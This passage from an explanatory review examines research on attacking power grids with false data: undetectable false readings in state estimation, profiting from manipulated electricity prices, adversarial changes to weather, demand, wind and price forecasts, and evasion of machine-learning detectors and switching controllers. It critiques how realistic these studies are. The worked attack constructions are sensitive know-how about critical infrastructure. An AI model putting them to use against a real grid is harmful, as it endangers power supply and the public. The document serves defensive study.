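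The attack can still work if the attacker's model of the grid is slightly wrong. Suppose the reactance of line 2–3 is really 1.25 but the attacker believes it is 1. The false readings from the table would then leave a residual of 0.013, below the threshold of 0.039. An attack three times as large would reach the threshold. This fits work that Deng and colleagues review on attackers with partial or outdated models, in which better knowledge allowed larger undetected errors. Not knowing that a line had gone out of service would be a much bigger mistake than a 25% error in one reactance.

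Attackers may also be able to use past meter readings instead of a secret model of the network, though they would still have to steal those readings. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes a generative model that learns from past readings how power flows respond to angles and voltages, then alters only the readings from meters the attacker controls.

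Generated readings may also contain signs that they are fake. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) examines whether they have less random noise than real meter readings. The standard residual test would miss this shortage of noise because it raises an alarm only when the residual is too large.

### The full equations

The linear model leaves out voltage levels and reactive power, the part of the flow that swings back and forth along a line and helps to hold up voltage. The full AC model replaces $Hx$ with a nonlinear function $h(x)$. An undetectable attack still exists, and Deng and colleagues give its form:

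$$a = h(\hat{x} + c) - h(\hat{x})$$

Subtracting $h(\hat{x}+c)$ from the false readings again leaves the original residual. The operator's software might compute slightly different angles, but only if they fit the false readings even better. The attacker now also needs $\hat{x}$, the operator's current estimate, at least for the part of the grid under attack, whereas in the linear model the same false amounts work at any hour.

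An attacker who uses the linear recipe against an operator with the full model leaves a mismatch in the readings. If every voltage in the loop were at its nominal level, the real-power readings would be nearly right, with a residual of about 0.003. But the false angle at bus 2 implies about 3.4 megavars less reactive power on line 1–2 (megavars are the reactive counterpart of megawatts), and the attacker hasn't changed the reactive-power reading there. The example exaggerates the mismatch because its angles are wider than those on most real lines.

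The 2011 paper acknowledges that attacks built on the linear model may have limited impact on large systems. But operators do use that model for some purposes, such as setting real-time electricity prices, because the full calculation is slower and doesn't always reach a solution.

### Profit through electricity prices

In *False Data Injection Attacks in Electricity Markets* (2010), Xie, Mo and Sinopoli worked out how a trader could profit from undetected false readings. Many electricity markets set a separate price at each bus, equal to the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. If losses are ignored, these prices are the same everywhere until a line reaches its limit. The line then can't carry any more cheap power, and prices on the far side rise.

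The markets also run twice, once a day ahead and once in real time, and they allow virtual bids. A virtual bidder buys power at a bus in one market and sells the same amount there in the other, without ever producing or using any. Write $\lambda$ for price, DA and RT for the day-ahead and real-time markets, and $P$ for the quantity. A trader who buys at bus 1 and sells at bus 2 a day ahead, then reverses both trades in real time, earns

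$$P\left[(\lambda_2^{DA} - \lambda_1^{DA}) + (\lambda_1^{RT} - \lambda_2^{RT})\right]$$

Suppose line 1–2 in the loop is full at its limit of 40 MW, so power costs $30 per MWh at bus 1 and $40 at bus 2. The trader buys 50 MWh at bus 1, sells 50 MWh at bus 2, and takes in $500. If the line is still full the next day and the prices are the same, reversing the trades costs $500 and the trader breaks even. But the operator in this theory calculates real-time prices after the fact and uses the state estimate to decide which lines were full. If false readings show only 30 MW on the line, the operator treats it as not full and calculates equal prices at the two buses. The trader can then reverse the trades at no cost and keep the $500.

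Xie and colleagues allow the false readings to increase the residual by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then look for the attack that moves the estimated flows as far as possible to the profitable side of their limits. The farther the flows are from their limits on that side, the more likely the attack is to produce the planned price difference despite random meter errors. They demonstrated the method on a 14-bus test network, and Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2011) presented it as a way to make consistent profits at selected pairs of buses.

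The scheme can also work in markets that don't calculate prices after the fact. *A Framework for Analyzing the Impact of Data Integrity/Quality* (Choi, 2014) analyses markets in which the operator plans several intervals ahead and is limited by how fast each plant can change its output. The operator uses a plant's estimated current output to work out how much it can produce in the next interval. By falsifying that estimate, an attacker can make a cheap plant appear unable to produce more, so that the operator calls on a more expensive one and the price rises. This resembles deliberately withholding the plant's capacity, and the residual test did not catch it in Choi's simulations.

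To profit this way, an attacker who controls the meters also needs a market account, has to commit money a day before knowing whether the attack will work, and has to predict which lines will be at capacity. The trades leave a record in the trader's name, and an account that keeps profiting on the same pair of buses could attract attention even if nobody suspects the meters.

### What the proof leaves open

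The proof rules out any detector that uses only the residual. The attack leaves the entire residual unchanged, not just its size, so even a neural network given only the residual would receive the same input with and without the attack. To catch the attack, an operator needs other information, such as protected meters, direct measurements of the angles, demand forecasts or the grid's recent history. How well detectors work with this information has to be tested in experiments.

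The proof also covers only the estimate. The 2009 paper warned that errors might grow in later calculations and lead to blackouts over large areas, but it simulated only the construction of attacks, not their effects on a running grid. In 2011 Liu and colleagues wrote that the impact depends on how operators use the data, and that experienced staff might notice something wrong. A dispatcher who saw demand at bus 2 of the loop drop from 30 MW to 10 MW within seconds might well call the substation before doing anything else.

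## Simulated attacks on forecasts of demand, wind and electricity prices

The residual test doesn't protect the weather data that forecasts take from outside the utility, because the temperature in one town only roughly limits the temperature in the next, whereas flows on connected lines have to add up exactly. Researchers have simulated how false weather data could affect forecasts of demand, wind power and prices. Their results depend a good deal on how they assume the operator responds to a bad forecast.

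### False weather data in demand forecasts

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) studied how attacks on demand forecasts, which were based on past demand and weather forecasts, could affect the operation of a power system. They also examined how an attacker could push a forecast in a chosen direction. According to Kortmann and Cramer, who review this work, black-box attacks could significantly worsen both the forecasts and the system's operation.

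Later researchers looked for stronger attacks on demand forecasts. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) attacks neural networks built from piecewise linear functions. Within each piece the forecast is linear, so an optimisation program can find the most damaging change exactly, whereas gradient methods only approximate it.

A grid has much less slack while its operator is restoring power after a blackout. The operator reconnects customers in stages and uses a demand forecast to decide how many the available supply can support. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) simulates an attacker who alters a few weather inputs to that forecast, which can cause the restoration plan to fail when the real demand appears. The attacker would need to cause the blackout or wait for one, and would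 then have little time to act.

### From forecast error to cut load

An example with invented figures shows when a bad forecast becomes a blackout. Suppose demand at the evening peak will be 40 GW and the operator holds a 3% reserve, or 1.2 GW. Energy from reserve costs €100 per MWh more than energy scheduled the day before, and cutting off customers costs society €10,000 per MWh. If the forecast is too low by $E$, the reserve is $R$, and the operator can start additional plants with capacity $U$ in time, then

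$$\text{load cut} = \max(0,\ E - R - U)$$

The table gives the outcome for a single hour.

| Forecast too low by | Reserve used if nobody notices | Load cut if nobody notices | Extra cost if nobody notices | Load cut if the operator starts 1.5 GW in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GW | 0.5 GW | 0 | €50,000 | 0 |
| 1.2 GW | 1.2 GW | 0 | €120,000 | 0 |
| 2.0 GW | 1.2 GW | 0.8 GW | €8.12 million | 0 |
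| 3.0 GW | 1.2 GW | 1.8 GW | €18.12 million | 0.3 GW |

The cost rises slowly until the forecast error exceeds the 1.2 GW reserve, and then jumps. An attack that raises the error from 0.5 to 1.0 GW costs €50,000 an hour, which the operator could easily attribute to unexpected weather.

If the forecast would have been 0.5 GW too low anyway, the attacker needs to add only 0.7 GW of error to reach 1.2 GW and exhaust the reserve. Suppose demand rises by 0.5 GW for each degree the temperature falls. The attacker would then have to make the temperature forecast 1.4 degrees too warm, and weather forecasts are often wrong by that much without an attack.

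An attack that causes no outages can still leave the grid with too little reserve to cover a plant failure. With a forecast 1.0 GW too low, only 0.2 GW of reserve is left. If a 1 GW plant then fails, the operator has to cut 0.8 GW of demand. A forecast that is too high is much less dangerous, since the operator only pays for plants that turn out not to be needed.

The last column shows why later forecasts matter. An operator who discovers a 2 GW error in the afternoon can start more plants without cutting off any customers. As the evening approaches, measurements of actual demand also become a better guide than yesterday's temperature forecast. To cause a blackout, the attacker has to hide the error until it is too late to start more plants.

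### Wind and solar forecasts

False weather data affects supply forecasts as well as demand forecasts. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting*, simulated an attacker who tampers with the online weather forecasts that feed solar and wind models. The attacker needs the forecasting model, or a good copy of it, to calculate what to change. In simulations on a standard 30-bus network, the attack caused severe economic losses and, in some simulations, a collapse of the power system.

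On a network that small, a few wind or solar farms can supply a large part of the power. On a national grid, forecast errors at different sites usually partly cancel, although a false weather feed could push them all in the same direction. A collapse also depends on how much reserve the operator has and whether anyone redoes the forecast, so the result is better evidence that a collapse is possible than that one is likely.

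In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) used full knowledge of the models' internals to attack two kinds of wind power forecasting model. One predicts the output of a single wind farm from its recent output and a short series of wind speed forecasts. The other predicts the output of all German wind farms from weather maps that cover five hours at a time and have 8,500 cells each. The attacker could change the wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second.

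The typical error of the single-farm models rose only from 12.9% of installed capacity to 15.3%. When Heinrich and colleagues allowed much larger changes, the false wind speeds often took on the same shape as the false power forecast, so the model's predictions were reasonable for the wind data it received. A forecaster who looked at both would see strong wind where the model predicted high output.

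The national model did far worse, with its error rising from 5.24% to 46.18%. Germany had 63.9 GW of wind capacity in 2021, so this equals a rise from about 3.3 GW to 29.5 GW. According to the power curve of a common turbine, a change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never alter output by more than 10% of capacity. The model was therefore reacting to patterns in the maps that have little to do with how turbines work. Random noise of the same size as the attack did no harm to the forecasts.

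Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference, since the national model takes 42,500 wind speeds for each hour it predicts. The attacker could also choose the shape of the false forecast, such as a steady rise or fall over eight hours. A smooth decline is more useful to an attacker than the largest possible error, because someone would quickly notice an unexplained 29.5 GW gap in the national wind forecast.

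The attacker would still have to alter the whole map before it reached the model. The German weather service publishes these maps, so a forecaster could compare the file with another copy. Heinrich and colleagues measured only forecast error and did not simulate reserves, dispatch or prices.

### The price of adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual way to make such a model more robust. At each training step, the developer computes the changes to the training data that would most damage the current model's forecasts, then trains the model to forecast correctly despite them. Heinrich and colleagues trained both wind models this way, using only altered examples.

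| Model | Training | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farm | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single wind farm | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |
| All of Germany | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| All of Germany | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |

For the national model, adversarial training removed most of the damage from attacks but raised the error when there was no attack by about 0.6 GW. If costs rose in proportion to the error, the training would be worthwhile only if attackers altered more than about 2.5% of forecasts, or nine days' worth a year. Very large errors cost disproportionately more, as the reserve example shows, so the real threshold is probably lower. For the single-farm model, the training had little effect on the error with or without an attack.

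The same trade-off appears in solar forecasting, according to research that Kortmann and Cramer review. The protection is also strongest against the kind of attack used in training, but an attacker can use a different kind.

A utility may not be able to retrain its forecasting model. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) study large pretrained models that apply language-model methods to series of numbers and can forecast demand with few or no local examples. They note that adversarial training can take a lot of computation for such models and may fit them too closely to known attacks. They assume that the utility cannot change the model's weights, so they try to detect and repair altered inputs before the model makes its forecast. They also assume that attackers can query the model the utility uses, which is more access than most outsiders would have.

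### Altered observations in weather models

An attacker could also try to corrupt the weather forecast itself. Weather services have traditionally simulated the physics of the atmosphere, but newer models learn from decades of past weather and can produce a global forecast within minutes on one computer. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked one of these models, Google's GenCast, in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*.

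They imagined an attacker who controls one of the roughly 100 satellites that supply data to weather services. Because one satellite has little influence, they let the attacker increase the normal error in the model's starting picture of the atmosphere by at most 0.25%. For 100 populated places and random dates in 2022, they tried to make the model predict extreme weather two days later.

An increase of about 0.08%, well below the 0.25% limit, was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the limit, the attack raised the predicted wind speed by 30.7 metres per second on average, and the predicted temperature by 24.6°C. A statistical test with perfect knowledge of the normal error would have caught only about 3% of the wind and heat attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

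Hiding real weather also worked. Imgrund and colleagues moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans and removed the 2006 European heat wave from the forecast. In a grid with a lot of air conditioning, hiding a heat wave would make the demand forecast much too low. But the attack overshot, and the model predicted 5–10°C around the North Sea during the heat wave. A human forecaster would surely have questioned that, though a more careful attacker could aim for an ordinary summer temperature.

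White-box access is a more reasonable assumption for weather models than for a utility's private model, because developers have published the leading weather models. If a weather service kept its model secret, an attacker who needed 1,000 queries and got one forecast every 12 hours would have to wait 500 days.

Reaching the data is harder. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished picture of global weather, whereas a hacked satellite would supply raw observations that the weather service blends with many others. This blending could weaken a carefully designed pattern of changes. They argue that their limit on the size of the changes accounts for the satellite's small influence, and that future models will take raw observations directly. The attacker would also have to keep altering the data, because the service makes a new forecast from new data every few hours.

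Imgrund and colleagues considered checking extreme forecasts against a traditional physics-based model but found this insufficient. An attack that hid extreme weather would not trigger the check, and when the two forecasts disagree, the learned one may be right. The first objection is weaker for a grid operator that compares several forecasts every day, whatever the weather. But the operator would still know only that the forecasts disagreed, and might have to hold more reserve until it became clear which one was wrong.

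In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast at chosen places without changing it elsewhere. Using rainfall and temperature data for 1,320 locations in North America, they found that earlier methods, including the one Heinrich and colleagues used, left visible traces far from the target and disrupted the usual similarity between neighbouring places. Their own method makes larger changes to fine detail and smaller ones to broad patterns, so the altered maps look more natural. It also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. They also describe research on poisoning a temperature model that several organisations train together, where false data from a few of them distorts forecasts over large regions.

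### False prices and factory schedules

A wrong forecast does harm only if it leads to a worse decision. Kortmann and Cramer traced the effects of false data through to a factory's electricity bill. Their price model is a fairly small neural network that predicts all 24 hourly prices for the next day from the previous day's prices and the public day-ahead forecasts of German demand, solar power and wind power. They trained it on data from 2023 and 2024 and kept November 2024 for testing.

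A second program then moves the factory's production into the hours forecast to be cheapest, within limits on the factory's power, its storage and how quickly it can change its output. Kortmann and Cramer calculated the bill at the true prices and compared it with the bill for running at a constant rate all day.

They tried two attacks, both using repeated gradient steps. In the untargeted attack, the attacker pushes the forecast as far as possible from its original values. In the mirror attack, the attacker tries to turn the day's prices upside down. If $y$ is the original forecast for an hour and $\mu$ is the day's average, the target for that hour is

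$$\hat{y} = \mu - 3(y - \mu)$$

The factor of three makes the reversed price swing larger than the predicted one. If the model predicts €50 at night and €60 by day, the average is €55 and the attacker aims for €70 at night and €40 by day. A small change to the inputs will usually move the forecast only part of the way to those prices.

Suppose €50 and €60 are also the true prices. An untargeted attack might lower both forecasts by €30, to €20 and €30. The factory still runs at night, so it loses nothing. A mirror attack that manages only to swap the two forecasts causes an error of €10 in each hour, but the factory now runs by day and pays €10 more for every megawatt-hour it moves from night to day.

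The simulation showed the same effect. Untargeted attacks caused forecast errors two to three times as large as mirror attacks did, yet mirror attacks cost the factories more. The cheapest schedule lies at a corner of the set of all feasible schedules, and false prices do harm only if they make a different corner look cheapest. When total production is fixed, adding the same amount to every price doesn't change which corner looks cheapest. A study that reports only forecast error could therefore misjudge which attacks do the most harm.

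Kortmann and Cramer also applied the mirror attack to models of four plants that use electricity to make metals or chemicals. They measured the changes in units of the inputs' standard deviations and judged that anything above 0.1 would be fairly easy to see.

| Plant | Saving from flexible scheduling, November 2024 | Loss with changes of 0.1 | Loss with changes of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4% of the saving) | €60,400 (75%) |
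| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

With the largest changes, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices and run at a constant rate. The figure of about 90% of savings kept therefore depends on somebody noticing changes above 0.1. Kortmann and Cramer chose that limit by looking at plots of the altered inputs, where larger changes produced odd jumps in the wind forecast. They didn't test whether factory staff or an automatic detector would notice these larger changes, and a factory that feeds the data straight into its scheduling program may have nobody checking it.

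More flexible factories lost more money, but about the same share of their savings. In summer, solar power makes midday electricity so reliably cheap that the mirror attack could not reverse the pattern, and flexible scheduling still saved money with changes of 0.5. In winter, changes of that size eliminated nearly all the savings.

Attackers seem to have little reason to try this. They would not profit from the factory's loss, and an attacker who knew the factory's private model would probably have access to more valuable things. The simulation also leaves out the factory's chance to recover. The day-ahead market publishes the true prices before the day begins, so the factory could revise its schedule and trade the difference in the intraday market, though perhaps at worse prices. Kortmann and Cramer studied only the day-ahead market and left intraday trading for future work.

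### Safeguards missing from the simulations

Reserve capacity, later forecasts, competing forecasts and people who notice that something is wrong can all keep a false forecast from causing serious harm. The main simulations include very few of these safeguards.

| Study | Reserve | Later forecasts | Competing forecasts | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues, wind power | No | No | No | No |
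| Imgrund and colleagues, weather | Outside its scope | Discussed only | Discussed only | No |
| Kortmann and Cramer, prices | Outside its scope | No intraday trading | No | Only as an assumed limit on visible changes |

The most important omission is probably the updated forecasts issued after the first one. An attacker who corrupts a single day-ahead forecast leaves the operator most of a day to find the mistake. To corrupt every update as well, the attacker needs lasting access to the data and must avoid detection repeatedly. In a simulation that stops at the first forecast, the two attacks look equally dangerous.

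Human correction is the hardest safeguard to judge, because it works best against the most obvious attacks. A dispatcher would probably reject a forecast with 30 GW of wind power missing, but might use the reserve to cover a 1 GW error on a cold evening because it looks like an ordinary bad forecast.

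## Simulated and test-bed attacks on grid monitoring and control

An attacker can corrupt a weather feed without entering a utility's network. Models that monitor the grid itself are harder to reach, because they take their inputs from meters, relays and messages between controllers. To manipulate one, an attacker must already be inside the network or control some of the sensors. Researchers who assume this access often report very high success rates. Whether those rates matter depends on what else the attacker could do with the same access, and on whether the attack would work outside the simulation.

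### Hiding disconnected lines

When a line goes out of service, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them, so dispatchers need to know quickly which line is out. If an attacker disconnects several lines and blocks the readings from that area, the control centre can use a neural network to infer from the remaining readings which lines are out. Ren and colleagues designed their November 2026 attack, HKD-ACPA, to mislead this kind of neural network and simulated it on the standard 30-bus and 118-bus test grids.

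The attacker trains a copy of the detector on readings from the target area and its neighbours, and on intercepted records of the detector's past outputs. A second program learns by trial and error on this copy which readings at neighbouring buses to alter. The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to set the size of each change. In the main experiment, the attacker could alter nine readings by up to 25% each and sent no queries to the real detector.

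An attack counts as successful if the detector found every attacked line before the attacker added false data but missed at least one afterwards.

| | 30-bus network | 118-bus network |
|---|---|---|
| Lines the attacker might have hit | 8 | 24 |
| Cases in which the detector found every attacked line before the false data | 258 of 1,000 | 408 of 1,000 |
| Success rate of HKD-ACPA in those cases | 74% | 46% |
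| Success rate of the best attack that queries the detector | 71% | 41% |
| Success rate of random changes | 24% | 25% |
| Intact lines wrongly flagged, before and after HKD-ACPA | 5%, then 50% | 30%, then 42% |

The success rates exclude every case in which the detector had already failed. On the 30-bus network, the detector missed at least one line in 742 of 1,000 cases before the attacker altered any readings, and the false data made it fail in another 191.

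Dispatchers would know that something was badly wrong during this attack too, because the attacker blocks readings from 8 of the 30 buses and the detector then flags half of the intact lines in the area. But they might send repair crews to the wrong place.

Two assumptions probably help the attacker. First, the attacker hits a random set of lines in each simulated case, so a copy of the detector trained on this data learns how the detector responds to missing lines. A real detector's past outputs would come almost entirely from ordinary days. Second, Ren and colleagues limit the number and size of the changes but report no requirement that the false readings fit the power-flow equations, though they suggest checking for this as a defence. The residual test might reject some of the false readings, although it has less to compare them with when many true readings are missing.

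### Imitating a fault

Some detectors learn only from genuine data. One example is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs data similar to its training data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm. This approach suits utilities, which have plenty of ordinary data and very few examples of attacks.

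*Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated attacks on an autoencoder that detects cyberattacks on a protective relay, which disconnects a line when the current exceeds a threshold. The simulated system has a power plant, three substations and four transmission lines. The attacker controls the current readings that reach the relay and knows the autoencoder's internals, as a disgruntled employee or a contractor who installed it might.

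The false current has to exceed the relay's threshold and produce a small reconstruction error. Khaw and colleagues searched for signals that did both, and their attack had a 100% success rate. They started the search from a fault simulated on a much smaller generator with different equipment, so the attacker needed no recordings from the target. The search failed when they started from ordinary current readings scaled up to look like a fault. The attacker therefore needs some idea of the shape of a real fault, which simulation software can supply.

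The signal only has to look right at one relay. Readings from the other end of the line and from neighbouring substations would show no fault. Engineers who compared the readings afterwards would probably realise that the fault was false, and a detector with access to them might catch it sooner.

### How the test can decide the result

An attack detector can score well because the test is too easy. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) compares eight types of model on a widely used public dataset from a laboratory grid with two generators, two lines and four relays. The dataset consists of 15 files full of nearly identical rows.

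Islam and Shihavuddin scored the detectors with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, does the same for normal data, and averages the two. Random guessing scores about 0.50. Their best model scored 0.905 when they split the rows at random between training and testing, but the same type of model scored 0.594 when they held out whole files for testing. In the random split, the model had already trained on near-copies of most of the test rows. Five earlier studies they checked reported scores of 0.89 to 0.94, and all five drew training and test rows from the same files.

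Measured robustness depends just as much on the choice of attack. One of the models, a quantum-kernel classifier, uses a simulated quantum computer to measure how similar two inputs are. An attack designed on another model lowered its score only from 0.56 to 0.52, which makes the classifier look robust. But an attack that used the classifier's own gradients lowered the score to 0.01, so nearly every answer was wrong. Black-box attacks on the models used about 600 queries for each altered row, far more than a utility's detector would normally answer for an outsider.

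Islam and Shihavuddin also ran tests on two simulated transmission grids, where the ordinary bad-data check flagged every row that an attacker had altered without respecting the power-flow equations. It flagged random noise as well. This result is a serious problem for studies that limit only the size of the changes, but it doesn't rule out attacks that obey the equations. The benchmark cites one such attack, which used queries to lower a detector's score on a 14-bus grid from 0.97 to 0.33.

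The size of these effects varies with the data. Islam and Shihavuddin identified seven testing choices that changed a result on the laboratory dataset. They checked four of them on the simulated grids, and none of the four effects reproduced in full. A published detector would therefore not necessarily lose 0.3 under a stricter test.

### Predictors of instability

A grid can have enough power and still be close to collapse, so researchers train models to warn of instability. *GAN-GRID* (Efatinasab, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to fool such a model without knowing its internals or its real data. The attacker uses a generator to produce data, submits the data to the model, and trains the generator on whether the model labels it stable. This took about 60 batches against a neural network and 20 against a decision-tree model, or roughly 16 and 6 minutes at one batch every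 16 seconds. Both models then labelled 99% of the generated data as stable.

The goal was easy, though, because the generated data didn't have to match the actual state of the grid or pass any physical check. The neural network was right 99.9% of the time on genuine data, so replaying a recording of a stable hour would have worked about as well. The GAN-GRID attacker has no recordings, but an intruder who can replace sensor data can usually read it too. On the decision-tree model, random noise with up to 50 tries per sample cut accuracy to about 4%, nearly as low as the 1% GAN-GRID achieved.

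The target was also simple. Efatinasab and colleagues used simulated data from a four-node network. The 12 inputs include how quickly customers react and how sensitive they are to prices, which ordinary meters don't measure.

*QSTAformer* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic task, predicting whether voltage in a simulated 39-bus grid with ten generators would recover in the first seconds after a short circuit. Motors can prevent recovery because they slow down when the voltage falls and then draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. No dispatcher could check a prediction in that time, so a false "stable" could delay emergency measures until too late.

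Li and colleagues tested an attacker who altered voltage readings by 1%, 3% or 5% of the nominal level, with full or partial knowledge of the model. The model's accuracy was above 99% before the attack. With partial knowledge, one attack method lowered it to about 20%, and two others made it collapse completely as the changes grew. Li and colleagues argue that the changes fall within normal measurement error. That is plausible at 1%, the usual limit for these sensors in steady conditions, but not at 5%. They limited only the size of the changes, so some altered readings might be inconsistent with the rest of the grid.

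After adversarial training, the accuracy of Li and colleagues' model under attack stayed above 95%. They mixed altered samples with clean ones and then divided the mixture into training and test sets. If they did not calculate new attacks against the retrained model, the 95% measures its resistance to attacks designed for the original model. Almost 8,000 of their 10,000 samples came from a generative model trained on about 2,000 simulated ones, so the test set may also contain near-copies of the training data. Islam and Shihavuddin's results show how much either problem can inflate a model's measured accuracy.

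### Controllers that switch lines

Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line by switching off a different one, which sends the power along other paths. A large grid has too many switching combinations to try them all, so researchers train reinforcement-learning agents on simulated grids to choose among them. An agent receives a reward when its actions keep the power flows within their limits.

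False readings could lead an agent to cause an overload. Suppose the same three-bus loop has a plant at bus 1 that produces 90 MW, and that line 1–2 can carry 42 MW and line 1–3 can carry 55 MW.

| | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Demand at bus 2 | 30 MW | 39 MW |
| Demand at bus 3 | 60 MW | 51 MW |
| Flow 1–2 (limit 42 MW) | 40 MW | 43 MW |
| Flow 1–3 (limit 55 MW) | 50 MW | 47 MW |
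| Flow 2–3 | 10 MW | 4 MW |
| Flow 1–2 if line 2–3 opens | 30 MW | 39 MW |
| Flow 1–3 if line 2–3 opens | 60 MW | 51 MW |

At the start, lines 1–2 and 1–3 are within their limits. The attacker makes 9 MW of demand appear to move from bus 3 to bus 2, so line 1–2 seems to be 1 MW over its limit. Opening line 2–3 appears to fix this, because the reported flows would become 39 and 51 MW, both within limits. In reality, it pushes line 1–3 to 60 MW, 5 MW over its limit. This is a load redistribution attack, so the residual test would not reject the false readings.

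A well-trained agent would make this switch, but so would a fixed rule or a person who trusted the same readings. The agent adds a weakness of its own only if changes too small to mislead a person can alter its decision.

The evidence on attacks against reinforcement learning in power grids is thin. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) surveyed 34 papers on attacks against learned grid models, of which seven covered attacks on reinforcement learning. Two assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, three assumed a black-box attacker, one tested both of these cases, and one assumed partial knowledge. Only one of the seven came with source code, and when Sánchez and colleagues followed the instructions, the program could not download its data.

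The survey covers work only up to 2023 and compares what the papers disclosed, not how much damage the attacks did. There is little public evidence of agents that switch lines on large grids by themselves, so these attacks have few real targets for now.

### What ran on real equipment

Laboratory data can make an experiment sound more realistic than it was. In some studies the attacker interferes with working equipment, but in many others the researcher only records data from the equipment and alters the recording afterwards. The altered recording may contain messages that a real controller would ignore.

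A laboratory at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology connects simulated power plants to real controllers and has a digital substation with relays from several manufacturers. Sánchez Collado used the laboratory to test several attacks for the doctoral thesis *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2026), which builds on the 2024 survey.

Sánchez Collado ran conventional attacks on the link between a controller and a simulated solar plant, such as changing values in transit and flooding the controller with messages. The recorded traffic contained 39,704 normal instances and 1,150 from attacks. Two detectors trained on it each caught 94.8% of the flooding instances. Sánchez Collado then used full knowledge of the detectors to change two features of the recorded instances, message address and message length. After this change, one detector caught none of the flooding instances and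 the other caught 1%.

The same changes cut the first detector's catch rate from 88.9% to zero on instances where the attacker had altered values in transit, but raised the second detector's to 100%. Sánchez Collado kept the new values within the range of the original data but did not send the changed messages over the network, where a message with a different address may no longer reach the part of the controller that the attacker wanted to change.

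Substations use satellite signals to keep their clocks aligned, and other researchers had already shifted the clock of a commercial time server with false signals. Sánchez Collado applied shifts of this kind to the training data of a detector that reads substation measurements. The detector's accuracy fell from 99.5% to between 93.3% and 97.8%, depending on the type of shift. The experiment altered the data directly and did not involve an attack on a real clock.

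One attack did run on real equipment from start to finish. A camera watched the front panels of three industrial controllers, and a neural network judged from the lights or display whether each was working normally. By pointing a low-power laser at the panels, Sánchez Collado made the network report false failures and miss real ones on all three controllers. But Sánchez Collado had also built the monitoring network, and did not test whether the attack affected control of the plant. Some simple colour filters restored the correct answers.

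| Study | What the attacker knew | Power-flow consistency | What the attack ran on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Local readings and past outputs | None reported | Simulated data |
| Khaw and colleagues | The whole detector | Not enforced between substations | Simulated signals |
| Islam and Shihavuddin | From outputs only to the whole model | Enforced in some tests on simulated grids | Laboratory recordings and simulated data |
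| Efatinasab and colleagues | The model's output | None | Simulated data |
| Li and colleagues | All or part of the model | None reported | Simulated data |
| Sánchez Collado, network traffic | The whole detector | Does not apply to message features | Laboratory recordings |
| Sánchez Collado, laser | The camera's view, plus a model to guide the laser | Does not apply | Three real controllers |

Other researchers can rarely check such results. Six of the 34 surveyed papers came with source code, and Sánchez Collado reports that only one of the six programs ran without repairs.

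### Why not just open the breakers?

An intruder who can falsify a relay's readings can already disconnect a line. Before trying any evasion, Khaw and colleagues fed large false currents to the relay in a real-time simulator, and the line tripped. The false currents didn't have to resemble a real fault, because the relay responds only to how high the current is and for how long. An intruder who controls the operator's computers can open the breakers directly, as intruders did in Ukraine in 2015.

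The main drawback of a crude attack is that it is easy to recognise. The autoencoder caught all of Khaw and colleagues' crude false currents and raised no false alarms. Dispatchers who know that a trip was false can reclose the breaker and start looking for the intruder. If the signal looks like a genuine fault, they may send a crew to inspect the line before reclosing the breaker, and the intruder can reuse the method elsewhere.

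The benefit of evading a detector depends on what the detector can do. If it only raises an alarm, an attack that doesn't try to evade it will have disconnected the line by the time anyone reads the alarm, and evasion serves to conceal the attack. If the detector can stop the relay from acting, the attacker has to evade it to disconnect the line. Utilities have good reason to be careful about letting a detector block a relay, since one that mistook a real fault for an attack would leave a damaged line connected.

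A delayed response can also turn a small outage into a larger one. If an attacker opened line 1–2 in the loop, all 90 MW would flow through line 1–3, which can carry 55 MW. Dispatchers would have to cut 35 MW of demand before the line overheated or its relay disconnected it. False data that pointed them to a different line could use up that time.

Attackers usually have only partial access to a grid. Someone who controls a few sensors may be unable to send commands to breakers, so deception could be the only attack available to them.

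These are reasonable arguments, but Ren and colleagues' experiments count missed lines and don't measure the delay, and no dispatchers took part in the simulations. Attackers also have simpler ways to confuse a control room. HKD-ACPA begins by blocking readings, and on the 118-bus network the detector missed at least one attacked line in 592 of 1,000 cases before the attacker falsified any readings.

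## Attacks on price-prediction models tested on historical market data

An attacker may need only a trading account to mislead a price-prediction model, because the attacker's own orders become part of the model's input. Researchers have mostly tested this idea with backtests, which provide good evidence that such models are fragile but much weaker evidence that an attacker could profit from misleading them.

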